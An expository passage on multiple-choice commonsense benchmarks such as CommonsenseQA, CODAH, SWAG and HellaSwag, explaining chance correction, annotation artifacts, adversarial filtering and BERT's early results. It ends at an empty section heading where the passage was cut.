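# CODAH and CommonsenseQA as tests of common sense in language models

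## What a multiple-choice test of common sense can show

CommonsenseQA and CODAH are sets of English multiple-choice questions that test language models for common sense. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. *COMMONSENSEQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presented 12,247 questions with five options each, and *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) presented 2,801 with four. Both groups of researchers wanted questions that people would find easy but the best models of the day would get wrong.

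Commonsense knowledge here means everyday facts about objects, people and events that nearly all adults know and seldom state. For example, if Simon hears a lawn mower, the mower is close to him and probably outdoors. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses the example that a turkey fits in a fridge but an elephant does not. Few people write such facts down because everybody knows them, so they may seldom appear explicitly in the text a program learns from.

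Common-sense knowledge is hard to test because people usually leave it unstated. Nobody has a full list of these facts to test a machine on, and a question that states the fact gives it away. Test makers therefore write questions that leave out the needed fact, and if the machine answers correctly, they infer that it supplied the fact itself. Most problems with these tests come from that inference.

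Two earlier tests were good but small. The Winograd Schema Challenge, set out by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern in a 2012 paper of the same name, consists of twin sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the best-known pair, a trophy will not go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gets one twin right and the other wrong, so it scores exactly 50%. Schemas were hard to produce in quantity. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Davis wrote most of them at about three an hour. The public collection holds 150. Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* describes a test of 1,000 questions about cause and effect. One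 question asks whether a man broke his toe because he got a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot.

The best entrant in the 2016 Winograd contest scored 58%, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By November 2019 a fine-tuned language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped to design the challenge, concluded that solving schemas does not, after all, show that a system can do commonsense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011, before any system did well, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow task.

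### How BERT and GPT-1 choose an answer

BERT, from Google, and GPT-1, from OpenAI, are the models that matter most for the early history of CommonsenseQA and CODAH. Both date from 2018 and learn in two stages. In pre-training, which uses large amounts of general text, BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, and GPT-1 learns to predict the next word. In fine-tuning, the pre-trained model trains further on examples of one task. BERT needs only one added output layer for this (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). A zero-shot test skips fine-tuning and shows the model no examples from the test.

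Take a question from CommonsenseQA: "If you needed a lamp to do your work, where would you put it?" The procedure runs as follows.

1. The program joins the question to one option, say "bedroom", with a marker between them, and feeds the pair to the model. It does the same for every other option.
2. For each pair the model computes a long list of numbers, and the output layer boils that list down to a single score, s.
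3. A function called the softmax turns the scores of all k options into probabilities that add up to 1:

   p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_k))

4. The option with the highest probability is the model's answer.

For instance, scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 become probabilities of about 56%, 21%, 8%, 8% and 8%, and the model picks the first option. During fine-tuning, the program compares these probabilities with the correct answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers (340 million in the larger version of BERT) so that the correct option gets a slightly higher probability next time.

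The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the model only has to score the right option higher than the distractors (the wrong options), however low that score is. It never has to give a reason. The model also reads every option in full, so if right answers tend to be longer than distractors or to contain certain words, fine-tuning will reward it for using those patterns just as it rewards common-sense knowledge.

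### Chance level and the chance-corrected score

Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing: 20% with five options, 25% with four and 50% with two. This makes raw accuracies awkward to compare, since 55% is a fair result on a five-option test and next to nothing on a two-option one. A standard correction puts them on one scale:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model with chance accuracy gets a corrected score of 0, and a model that answers every question correctly gets 1. The formula assumes that a model can answer a share s of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s) × chance, and solving for s gives the corrected score.

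Fine-tuned BERT scored 55.9% on CommonsenseQA when the set came out. Corrected for guessing, that is (0.559 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.45. It scored 67.5% on CODAH, which corrects to (0.675 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.57. Summaries that put BERT near chance on these two sets are therefore wrong, and luck cannot explain its scores. Guessing on the roughly 1,200 test questions of CommonsenseQA would typically miss 20% by about one percentage point, and BERT was 36 points above it. For comparison, the best Winograd entrant in 2016 scored 58%, which corrects to 0.16.

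However, the assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random is crude. A model that can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two gets 50%, and a corrected score of 0.33, without being sure of any answer. The corrected score works well as a common scale, but it does not count the facts a model knows.

### Readings of a low score and a high score

A low score has at least four possible explanations, and they call for different checks.

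- **The knowledge is missing.** This is the reading that test makers usually have in mind. If it is right, the model should also fail when someone asks for the same fact in other ways.
- **The knowledge is there but the model does not apply it.** One CommonsenseQA question asks what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet, and the options include "eat ice cream" and "fresh cake". A model might connect ice cream with cold and cake with sugar, and still choose the cake because it never checks an option against both conditions. Rewording the question, or more practice on the format, ought to help such a model.
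- **Training failed.** Fine-tuning sometimes breaks down and leaves a model that does no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues saw this happen to BERT in rare cases. The telltale sign of a failed run is a score at chance level that jumps when someone repeats the training from a different random starting point.
- **The question is bad.** Two options may both be defensible, or the answer key (the set of options that the benchmark counts as correct) may be wrong. Chen and colleagues collected 4,149 questions and kept 2,801, after throwing out those with several good answers or none, along with misspelt and duplicate ones. Human accuracy on the same questions is the usual check, because a bad question trips people up as well.

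A model can get a high score by applying the knowledge the questions call for or by exploiting annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the way people wrote the dataset that give away answers without that knowledge. It may do both, knowing some answers and picking others by their wording. A model trained on much of the web may also have already seen the test with its answers. Levesque and colleagues allowed for this in 2012, when they called their schemas "Google-proof" on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers online.

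### Annotation artifacts and the answer-only test

The term "annotation artifacts" comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which studied a related task. Paid workers had read one sentence, the premise, and written a second sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Workers in a hurry tend to write a contradiction by adding "not", so a simple word-counting program could classify the second sentences fairly well without seeing the premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of a contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of artifacts in sentences written by language models.

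Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) introduced the classic multiple-choice test of common sense, the Story Cloze Test, in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. A program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, Tom takes Sheryl to a carnival, wins her some stuffed bears and gets down on one knee by the Ferris wheel. The program must choose whether he asks her to marry him or wipes mud off his boot. As precautions, the same worker wrote both endings to a story, each ending had to sound sensible by itself, and three other people checked the cases, keeping only 3,742 of 13,500. Humans scored 100%, while the best program the group tried scored 58.5%, against a chance level of 50%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues were confident that any model that did well would be showing "some level of deeper story understanding".

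About a year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) refuted that claim in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*. They trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short runs of words and letters. Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words on average against 8.47) and used more pronouns, while wrong ones used more negative words such as "hates". The classifier chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system of the day. Corrected for chance, that is 0.45, the same as BERT's first result on CommonsenseQA. One person wrote both endings in each pair, so the differences came from being told to write a wrong ending, not from personal style.

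Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to repair the test. They had workers turn the last sentence of a complete story into a wrong ending, keeping its length within three words of the original and without simply inserting a "not". On the new version, the leading system's score fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. Their own classifier, which used only the endings, fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, so it then scored higher than the leading system, which also used the stories. The rewriting had weakened the artifacts but not removed them, and the endings-only classifier had to be run again to show how much remained.

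The general form of this check is the answer-only test, in which researchers remove the question and then train and test a model on the options alone. A score well above chance means that the options themselves contain clues to the right answer. How serious a problem this is is a matter of judgement, because using some of those clues can take common sense. Chen and colleagues give the example of an option in which someone picks up a phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone, which a reader can rule out without seeing the question.

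The answer-only test also cannot detect a giveaway that lies in the pairing of question and option, so a low score does not rule one out. Levesque and colleagues rejected a schema about a racecar passing a school bus because "racecar" and "fast" go together so often that a program could link them without working out which vehicle passed the other.

A high answer-only score also does not prove that a model given the whole question relies on the options' wording. COPA provides a rare direct comparison. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found single words in COPA that hint at the right answer, and evidence that BERT used them. The researchers then built a balanced version in which those words no longer helped, and BERT did about as well as before. RoBERTa, a later model with the same design, did not seem to have relied on the cues in the first place.

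## Wrong answers chosen by machine in SWAG and HellaSwag, 2018–2019

Sharma and colleagues had asked people to write subtler wrong endings, but clues to the answer remained. In August 2018, a group in Seattle instead used one program to write wrong endings and another to pick out the hardest ones. The group's paper, *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), presented the resulting set of about 113,000 questions.

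Each SWAG question comes from two consecutive captions of a YouTube clip or a film. The model gets the first caption and the subject of the second, and has to choose the rest of the second from four options. For example, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. In one option she smiles with someone as the music plays, in another she is in the crowd, and in the real caption she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. CODAH later adopted this format and used SWAG's questions as extra training data.

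### How adversarial filtering works

The wrong endings came from an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, which the group had trained first on books and then on video captions. A language model of that generation tends to use words that fit the topic while describing things that make little physical sense, which is what a distractor in this test should do. Many of its endings are also easy to spot as machine text. Adversarial filtering, the method that SWAG introduced, is meant to weed those out:

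1. For each context the language model writes 1,023 different endings, and the program assigns nine of them to the question.
2. The program splits the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. The classifier then scores the endings in the smaller part. A generated ending counts as easy if the real ending gets a higher score. The program replaces two easy endings per question with others from the pool that score higher.
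5. The program makes a new random split, trains again and repeats until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the real ending scores 1.0 and two of the assigned endings score 0.2 and 0.4. Both are easy to reject, so the program might replace them with endings that score 0.9 and 1.5. The ending that scores 1.5 now scores higher than the real one, so the classifier gets the question wrong. The new split in every round stops the program from merely exploiting the mistakes of one classifier trained on one set of questions.

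Zellers and colleagues also defined what the procedure is after. For a set D of N questions and a type of model f, they wanted a high value of

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σ_i loss(f trained on D without question i, tested on question i)

A model of this type should do badly on a question even after training on all the others. Computing I exactly would require training a separate model for each question, so the random splits approximate it.

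The classifier in SWAG was deliberately shallow. It combined four small models that used features such as the length of an ending, how predictable its words were, which words it contained and the order of its common words. Its accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance. The group wanted to remove only stylistic clues, and did not target endings that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose.

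Crowd workers then marked the real ending and five filtered ones as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The researchers kept the real ending as the right answer if it was among those two, which happened 73.7% of the time, and threw out generated endings that workers had called gibberish or ranked best. This step was necessary because workers called a third of the generated endings likely.

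### BERT's 86% on SWAG

The best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%, while people scored 88%. The model combined ESIM, a network for comparing two sentences, with word representations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. By October, Devlin and colleagues had fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on SWAG and reached 86.3%, while GPT-1 scored 78.0%. Corrected for chance, the best score rose from 0.46 to 0.82 in about two months. The New York Times reported on "a machine that can finish your sentence".

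It is hard to tell from these figures whether BERT had matched people. The 88% human score comes from the majority vote of five crowd workers on only 100 questions, so its standard error is about three percentage points. A single worker scored 82.8%, and SWAG's first author scored 85%.

In the original SWAG results, an LSTM with ELMo's word representations had already scored about 43% when it saw only the endings, compared with 25% by chance. The shallow filter had therefore missed some clues in the endings, and Zellers and colleagues wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained.

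Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, went back to find out how BERT had done so well. They fine-tuned and tested BERT-Large on altered versions of SWAG, with these results:

- With the questions intact, it scored 86.7%.
- With the context removed, so that only the four endings were left, it scored 74.8%.
- With the context in place but the words of each ending in random order, it lost less than 10 points.
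- With the context removed and the endings shuffled as well, it still scored 60.4%.

The last figure is slightly higher than the best ELMo model had managed with everything in place.

The second version is an answer-only test, in which BERT kept about four fifths of its margin over chance. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had independently run the same test with a weaker BERT. It scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, again keeping about four fifths of its margin. A model can evidently do well on SWAG without the context.

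HellaSwag also tested BERT with different numbers of training questions. BERT scored above 59% after training on only 64 questions, while the ELMo model had needed the whole training set of about 73,000 to reach that score. BERT needed about 16,000 to approach human accuracy.

Sixty-four training questions cannot teach a model much about everyday events, so BERT must have learned most of what it used in pre-training. The learning curve doesn't show whether this was knowledge of such events or just a good sense of what human writing looks like. The improvement from 64 to 16,000 questions is also ambiguous, because more examples could help BERT to apply what it had already learned or to recognize patterns in the text generated by SWAG's language model.

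To see where the clues came from, the group ran adversarial filtering again with BERT-Large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however long the filter ran, because the pool held too few endings that could fool it. When GPT-1 generated the endings, accuracy dropped below 30%. SWAG's main weakness was therefore the language model that generated its wrong answers, and a better filter alone could not have fixed it.

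### HellaSwag and a near-chance score made by filtering

HellaSwag, released in 2019, has 70,000 questions in the same format. GPT-1 wrote the wrong endings, and the filter was designed to make the target model, BERT-Large, fail. About 25,000 questions use video captions. The other 45,000 use passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and the model must choose the next two sentences.

Zellers and colleagues tried endings of one, two and three sentences and settled on two. Longer endings gave GPT-1 more chances to make mistakes, which made them easier for both people and BERT to reject. After filtering, BERT's accuracy was about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two and 50% on three. They called the middle a "Goldilocks zone", in which the text is nonsense to people but the model still cannot detect it.

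Workers then checked the questions in several rounds. They saw the real ending mixed with five generated ones, and the group replaced generated endings that seemed realistic. The group then kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. The table gives accuracy before and after this check.

| Questions | BERT-Large | People |
|---|---|---|
| Video captions, before the check | 25.5% | 60% |
| Video captions, final test set | 51.7% | 94.0% |
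| WikiHow, before the check | 41.1% | 93.5% |
| WikiHow, final test set | 45.0% | 96.5% |
| HellaSwag as a whole, final test set | 47.3% | 95.6% |

BERT's near-chance score of 25.5% in the first row is weak evidence that it knows nothing about everyday events. People got only 60% on the same kind of question, so in many cases they also preferred a machine-written ending to the real one. The filter keeps any ending that BERT cannot reject, including some that are reasonable.

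Given a large enough pool of good endings, the filtering procedure pushes its target model towards chance, whatever that model knows. The same would happen if people took BERT's place as the filter. The program would replace every ending that people could tell was wrong, until only endings as good as the real one were left. People would then score about 25%, and nobody would conclude that they lack common sense.

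BERT's score on video captions doubled after people cleaned up the questions. Much of that rise probably came from removing endings that were not really wrong. Some may have come from longer training, since the group fine-tuned BERT for three passes through the data during filtering and up to ten on the finished set. The human score of 94% also partly reflects selection, because the group kept the questions on which workers agreed.

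The score also depended on which model was used for filtering. Before any human check, BERT-Large scored 41.1% on WikiHow endings filtered against BERT-Large itself, and 63% on endings filtered against the smaller BERT-Base. Phang, Chen and colleagues later found on other datasets that such methods lowered the target model's score disproportionately (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, 2021).

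Even so, BERT-Large scored highest of all the models on HellaSwag. GPT-1 scored 41.7%, and the ELMo model that had reached 59.2% on SWAG scored 33.3%. So the filter had selected endings that were hard for every model the group tried, not just for BERT-Large. Since people rejected nearly all of these endings after the check, the remaining gap of 48 points is much better evidence of missing ability than the 25.5% was. In one example, a man takes out a sharpening stone and a knife, and BERT wrongly predicted with certainty that he would next use the knife to smooth the stone.

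Failed runs also gave BERT scores near 25% in some rounds of filtering, and the group skipped the replacement step in those rounds. Otherwise, the program would have replaced endings based on the output of a classifier that had learned nothing.

Later researchers changed the method so that it no longer needed a pool of spare answers. *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of Winograd-style questions, introduced AFLite, which fine-tunes a model once and then uses many simple classifiers to find questions whose answers are too easy to predict. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to the inference data with the telltale "not" described above. The filter cut the data to about a fifth of its size, and the accuracy of RoBERTa, the filtering model, fell to 62.6%. Models trained on a random fifth of the data did nearly as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller size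 did not cause the drop.

Zellers and colleagues also extended a line through the scores of existing models to estimate how much computing it would take to reach human accuracy on HellaSwag. The result was a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or over 100,000 years, unless methods improved. They expected this kind of test to stay unsolved until machines could write text without such mistakes. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of options and writes no text, scored 95.5% zero-shot on HellaSwag's validation questions, where people score 95.7%. Jev's makers have not published its training data, which may have included the questions.

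### Is BERT a "rapid surface learner"?

Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners". They argued that BERT's success on SWAG depended on fine-tuning, during which it mostly learned the statistical patterns of one dataset.

The ablations are good evidence for the first part of the claim, that a model could solve most of SWAG from clues in the endings. The evidence for the second part, that BERT had little common sense to apply, is weaker.

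Zellers and colleagues concluded, mainly from a transfer experiment, that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow questions, a kind of text that SWAG lacks, it scored 28%. But the filter had picked HellaSwag's wrong endings because BERT mistook them for the right ones, and even training on HellaSwag got BERT only to 42.9% on the WikiHow part, so training on SWAG could not be expected to raise the score much. Transfer worked better in the other direction. After training on HellaSwag, BERT scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, which HellaSwag lacks.

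Fine-tuning also looks less important in a test by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), reported in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*. They joined each ending to its context, used the model to calculate each word's probability given the others, and chose the ending with the highest average. BERT-Large scored 68.3% on SWAG this way without any fine-tuning, so most of its margin over chance existed before fine-tuning. This does not prove common sense, because the model also gives low probabilities to clumsy machine text. The opposite distortion affected GPT-1, which scored 60.3% on SWAG but 26.1% on HellaSwag's video captions, where GPT-1 had written the wrong endings and so gave them high probabilities.

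As with the phone in Chen and colleagues' example, rejecting an absurd ending may take common sense. One wrong ending in SWAG has a cook who "stirs the dough into a kite". Ruling it out takes some knowledge of dough and kites, but the two words are also an odd pair in any order. Simple word statistics help little, since fastText, a program that counts words and short phrases, scored only 27% to 29% on SWAG's endings alone. BERT got 60.4% from endings with their words shuffled. Much of that difference probably came from pre-training, from which BERT had learned which words belong together. That knowledge is partly about style and partly about the world, and the ablations cannot separate the two.

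The shuffling result is also weaker evidence than it first appears because a shuffled ending keeps most of its content. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) used a program that searches for the most probable order of a jumbled sentence, and found that the words of an English sentence can rarely form another sentence with a substantially different meaning. BERT had also trained on shuffled endings and could adapt to them. *What BERT is not* (2019) reports that, without such training, shuffling the first sentence of a fill-in-the-word test notably lowered BERT's accuracy.

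RoBERTa's results on COPA have already shown that a model doesn't necessarily rely on clues in the options. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the inference task with premises and second sentences. They took examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. One edit moved a girl on an ox from a green field to the Sahara, which made the second sentence, that she is riding in a desert, true. RoBERTa changed its answer to match more than 70% of the time for all but one kind of edit. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data. On SWAG, BERT lost 12 points without the context,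 so it used the context at least sometimes. Trichelair and colleagues interpreted their own gap of 11 points as a sign of some "understanding".

Once models improved, HellaSwag had the same weakness as SWAG. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models ten worked examples and then only the four endings, and the best model scored 58.5%. They suspected stylistic clues, because people had written the right endings and a machine had written the wrong ones. But three of the four models did better than with the endings alone when asked to guess the missing context from the endings and then answer their own question, which requires more than spotting surface clues.

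Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that 85.1% of HellaSwag's validation questions contain wildly implausible wrong endings, according to a language model's annotations. In one, the recommendation for a car is "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". On average, models gave the same answer to 68% of questions without the context, and Chizhov and colleagues concluded that HellaSwag is a poor measure of common sense. However, a model that used the context could still give the same answer without it. In their figures, removing the context lowers the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 2.5 from about 84% to 62%, which is over a third of its margin over chance. BERT lost a fifth of its margin on SWAG, although it had the advantage of training on endings alone.

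## CommonsenseQA and its first results, 2018–2019

A language model wrote the wrong answers in SWAG and HellaSwag, and a filter kept the hardest ones. CommonsenseQA, which appeared in the same year as SWAG, was built without a model. People wrote the questions, and most of the answer options come from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday concepts joined by labelled relations. The questions are difficult because the distractors have much in common with the right answer. Nobody selected the distractors based on BERT's errors, so a low score is not a result of filtering.

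### ConceptNet

*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph in which each node is a word or short phrase and each link has a label. For example, the triple (dog, HasA, tail) means that a dog has a tail. The graph has 36 core relations, including AtLocation, Causes, UsedFor and PartOf.

The links that look most like common sense came from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from the public, and from online games designed to make players state such facts. These links are a small part of the 21 million in the 2016 release. The dictionary site Wiktionary supplied 18.1 million, many of which only connect a word with its translations or other forms.

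A ConceptNet link records little about the concepts it joins. The graph links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" by AtLocation, but these links do not record that water drops from a waterfall or that a bridge keeps your feet dry. CommonsenseQA's designers used the graph to find similar concepts and relied on people to think of the differences that the graph leaves out.

### From the graph to the questions

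Talmor and colleagues built the set in five steps.

1. They started from 32 million triples and dropped vague relations such as RelatedTo, along with IsA, which other researchers had already studied a good deal. They also dropped concepts that were not English or ran to more than four words, and pairs with nearly the same spelling. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations.
2. They looked for three triples with the same source concept and the same relation, such as river–AtLocation–waterfall, river–AtLocation–bridge and river–AtLocation–valley. There were about 43,000 such groups.
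3. A crowd worker saw the source concept and the three answers, but not the relation, and wrote three questions. Each question had to mention the source concept and to have a different one of the three as its only right answer. Workers were to avoid giveaway words, such as "open" in a question about a door.
4. For each question the worker added two more distractors. One came from the other concepts that ConceptNet joins to the source by the same relation. The worker made up the other, which was supposed to look plausible but be easy for a person to dismiss.
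5. Two other workers tried each question, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This check removed 15% of the questions.

The table shows the result for "river", with the questions shortened.

| Question | Right answer | Rest of the group | Added from the graph | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where on a river could an upright cup catch water on a sunny day? | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble | mountain |
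| Where could you stand to see water falling and stay dry? | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream | bottom |
| Where are you if you cross with wet feet and a dry body? | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank | island |

To answer the first question, you have to realize that water must come from above to land in an upright cup, and that on a sunny day it won't be rain. Knowing that waterfalls are related to rivers doesn't help, because the other options are too. In the second question, the words "water falling" even favour a wrong answer. The third question is less successful, because wet feet rule out the bridge, but it is hard to see why the answer should be the valley and not the bank.

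Grouping the answers in threes gives some of the protection that twin sentences give the Winograd schemas. Each of the three answers is right once and wrong twice, so a program that always chooses "waterfall" for questions containing "river" answers one in three correctly. The two added distractors lack this protection because they are never correct within the group.

A later check suggests that the design did keep the simplest kind of word association from revealing the answer. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, counted how often each option appeared with the source concept in a million Wikipedia documents. The right answer had the highest count in only 18.2% of questions, slightly below chance. This test covers only the source concept, though, and other words in a question can also point to the answer.

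Workers wrote 16,242 questions, of which 12,247 were published. The published questions cost 33 cents each, or roughly $4,000 in total. Ten of the 122 writers produced more than 85% of the questions. Most researchers have since used version 1.11, which has 12,102 questions: 9,741 for training, 1,221 for development and 1,140 for testing. The test answers are secret, so researchers must submit their predictions to get a score.

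The set covers some kinds of common sense much more than others. Almost half of the questions (47.3%) came from the AtLocation relation and another 17.3% from Causes. The question writers did not see the relation, so they often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" comes from an AtLocation link but is about social conventions. The researchers also checked by hand what knowledge 100 of the questions required. They found that 41 required knowledge of where things are, 23 of cause and effect, and 15 of social conventions. Many required more than one kind.

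### The first scores

Talmor and colleagues tested a range of models, the simplest of which had no training on CommonsenseQA. One turned each word into a list of numbers (a word vector), averaged the vectors for the question and for each option, and picked the option whose average was closest to the question's. Another used an older language model to calculate which option made the most probable text. For "What is usually next to a door?", it would compare the probability of "Wall is usually next to a door" with that of the same sentence using each of the other options.

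| Model | Training on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | no | 20% | 0 |
| Word vectors or older language model | no | 22.3–29.1% | 0.03–0.11 |
| BiDAF++, a reading model with web text | yes | 32.0% | 0.15 |
| ESIM, best version | yes | 34.1% | 0.18 |
| GPT-1 | yes | 45.5% | 0.32 |
| BERT-Large | yes | 55.9% | 0.45 |
| People | no | 88.9% | 0.86 |

The models that scored near chance did not have BERT's pre-training. Most of them were also not trained on the questions, but one that was, a small network on top of word vectors, scored only 20.4%. Talmor and colleagues described BERT's result as "much higher than random" and took it as a sign that language models store a lot of information related to common sense.

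The human score comes from 100 random questions, each answered by five crowd workers who did not have to pass a qualification test. Because the sample is so small, the score has a standard error of about three percentage points. It also depends on how answers are counted. On an earlier version of the set, the majority vote of five workers was right 95% of the time, but their individual answers were right only 89% of the time. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, later got 87.4% from majority votes on 125 questions, so a figure in the high eighties seems about right. BERT scored about 33 points below the human score.

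That earlier version had 9,500 questions with three options each, and GPT-1 scored 54.8% on it. Its score fell to 45.5% on the five-option version, but chance level also fell, from 33% to 20%. Corrected for chance, GPT-1 scored 0.32 on both versions, so the lower raw score doesn't by itself show that the new questions were harder. The added distractors seem to have been about as effective against GPT-1 as the original ones.

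### BERT's 92% with random distractors

In the first of two controls, Talmor and colleagues replaced the distractors with concepts drawn at random from the rest of the set. BERT-Large then scored 92.3%, or 0.90 after correcting for chance.

This rules out a failed run as the explanation for the 55.9%. BERT had evidently learned the format and could connect questions to the right subject. The result also confirms that the difficulty comes from the wrong answers, since only those had changed.

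The control mostly measures whether a model can identify what a question is about, which fairly crude models could do by 2018. BERT's 92.3% is therefore not the share of questions for which it had the necessary knowledge. If the alternatives to "waterfall" are words such as "unemployed" and "first class", a model only needs to pick the word associated with rivers. A trained model that averaged word vectors ignored word order, so it could not have worked out where to hold a cup. On the three-option version, it still scored 80.2% with random distractors, compared with 41.5% with the real ones.

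### Why overlap between training and test lowered the score

The second control is how the questions are divided between training and testing. The official split is random, so questions about rivers can appear in both sets. The researchers also made a split by source concept, which puts all the river questions in the same set. BERT scored 63.6% on this split, compared with 55.9% on the random one.

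Talmor and colleagues suggested that memorizing hurts a model here, although overlap between training and test questions usually makes a test easier because the model can reuse what it has memorized. Suppose the waterfall and valley questions are in the training set and the bridge question is in the test set. Fine-tuning has then taught the model twice that "bridge" is a wrong answer to a question about rivers, and once each that "waterfall" and "valley" are right. All of this training favors wrong answers to the test question, where "bridge" is correct.

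The set has about 12,200 questions and only 2,254 source concepts, an average of more than five questions per concept, so this must happen often. The untrained models did about equally well on both divisions, which also fits the explanation. The questions were therefore no easier in the second division, and only models that had trained on the set could be misled by it. A more capable program might have exploited the pattern by favouring the options that had not yet been right. BERT apparently did not do this, or did not gain enough from it.

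The difference of almost eight points is well beyond sampling error. The same pre-trained BERT gives more right answers when fine-tuning does not steer it away from them, so some of its errors on the official test don't come from missing knowledge. Corrected for chance, BERT scores 0.55 on the division by concept and 0.45 on the random division, and the higher score is arguably the better estimate of what it could do. Talmor and colleagues nevertheless chose the random division as the main one because it was harder for models.

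### BERT's mistakes

To see what kinds of questions BERT got wrong, the researchers sorted 100 development questions by hand. BERT correctly answered 77.7% of those with surface clues, meaning words in the question that go with the right answer. It correctly answered 42.8% of questions with a negation and 23.8% of those where the answer had to meet two conditions, like the ice cream that had to be both cool and sweet.

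BERT seems to rely on association and to struggle when a question requires an extra step, but the groups of questions were very small. The score of 42.8% on negation fits three right answers out of seven, and the 23.8% on questions with two conditions fits five out of 21. The 95% confidence interval for the negation score runs from about 10% to 82%, so that score is almost uninformative. The score for two conditions is a little more informative, with an interval from about 8% to 47%. BERT very probably did worse on these questions than on those with surface clues.

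Deciding what counts as a surface clue can also be circular. The researchers could see GPT-1's answers on the three-option version when they marked the words they thought had helped or misled it, and a helpful clue is easier to find in a question the model got right. Their analysis also includes two examples that show negation is an unreliable guide to difficulty. GPT-1 correctly answered that a cow that is not real could be found in a fairy tale, but when asked what in a bookstore isn't for sale, it missed "carpeting" among options that included "magazines". A model could get the first question right by associating "not real" with "fairy tale".

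*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), whose authors included two of the CommonsenseQA researchers, tested both weaknesses with many more questions. For negation, a model had to choose between "not" and an intensifier such as "really" in sentences like "It was ___ hot, it was really cold." BERT-Large, with no fine-tuning, scored 51%, where guessing gives 50%. After training on such sentences it reached 82%, but a simple network with no pre-training beyond word vectors reached 80%. There is therefore little evidence that BERT had learned this use of "not" in pre-training.

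BERT did better on two-condition questions that the researchers generated from ConceptNet. In one, the model had to choose whether a pen, a spoon or a computer is usually located at hand and used for writing. Each wrong option met only one of the conditions. BERT-Large reached 75% after fine-tuning, compared with 49% for a network without its pre-training and 33% for guessing. The five out of 21 therefore does not show that BERT was generally unable to find an answer that fits two conditions.

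When the researchers replaced "and" with nonsense such as "blah", BERT-Large's score dropped by only about two points. The model may simply have picked the option with the strongest ties to both halves of the question. But most people could also work out what is "located at hand blah used for writing", so the small drop is weak evidence that BERT did not understand "and".

### Web text and more training questions

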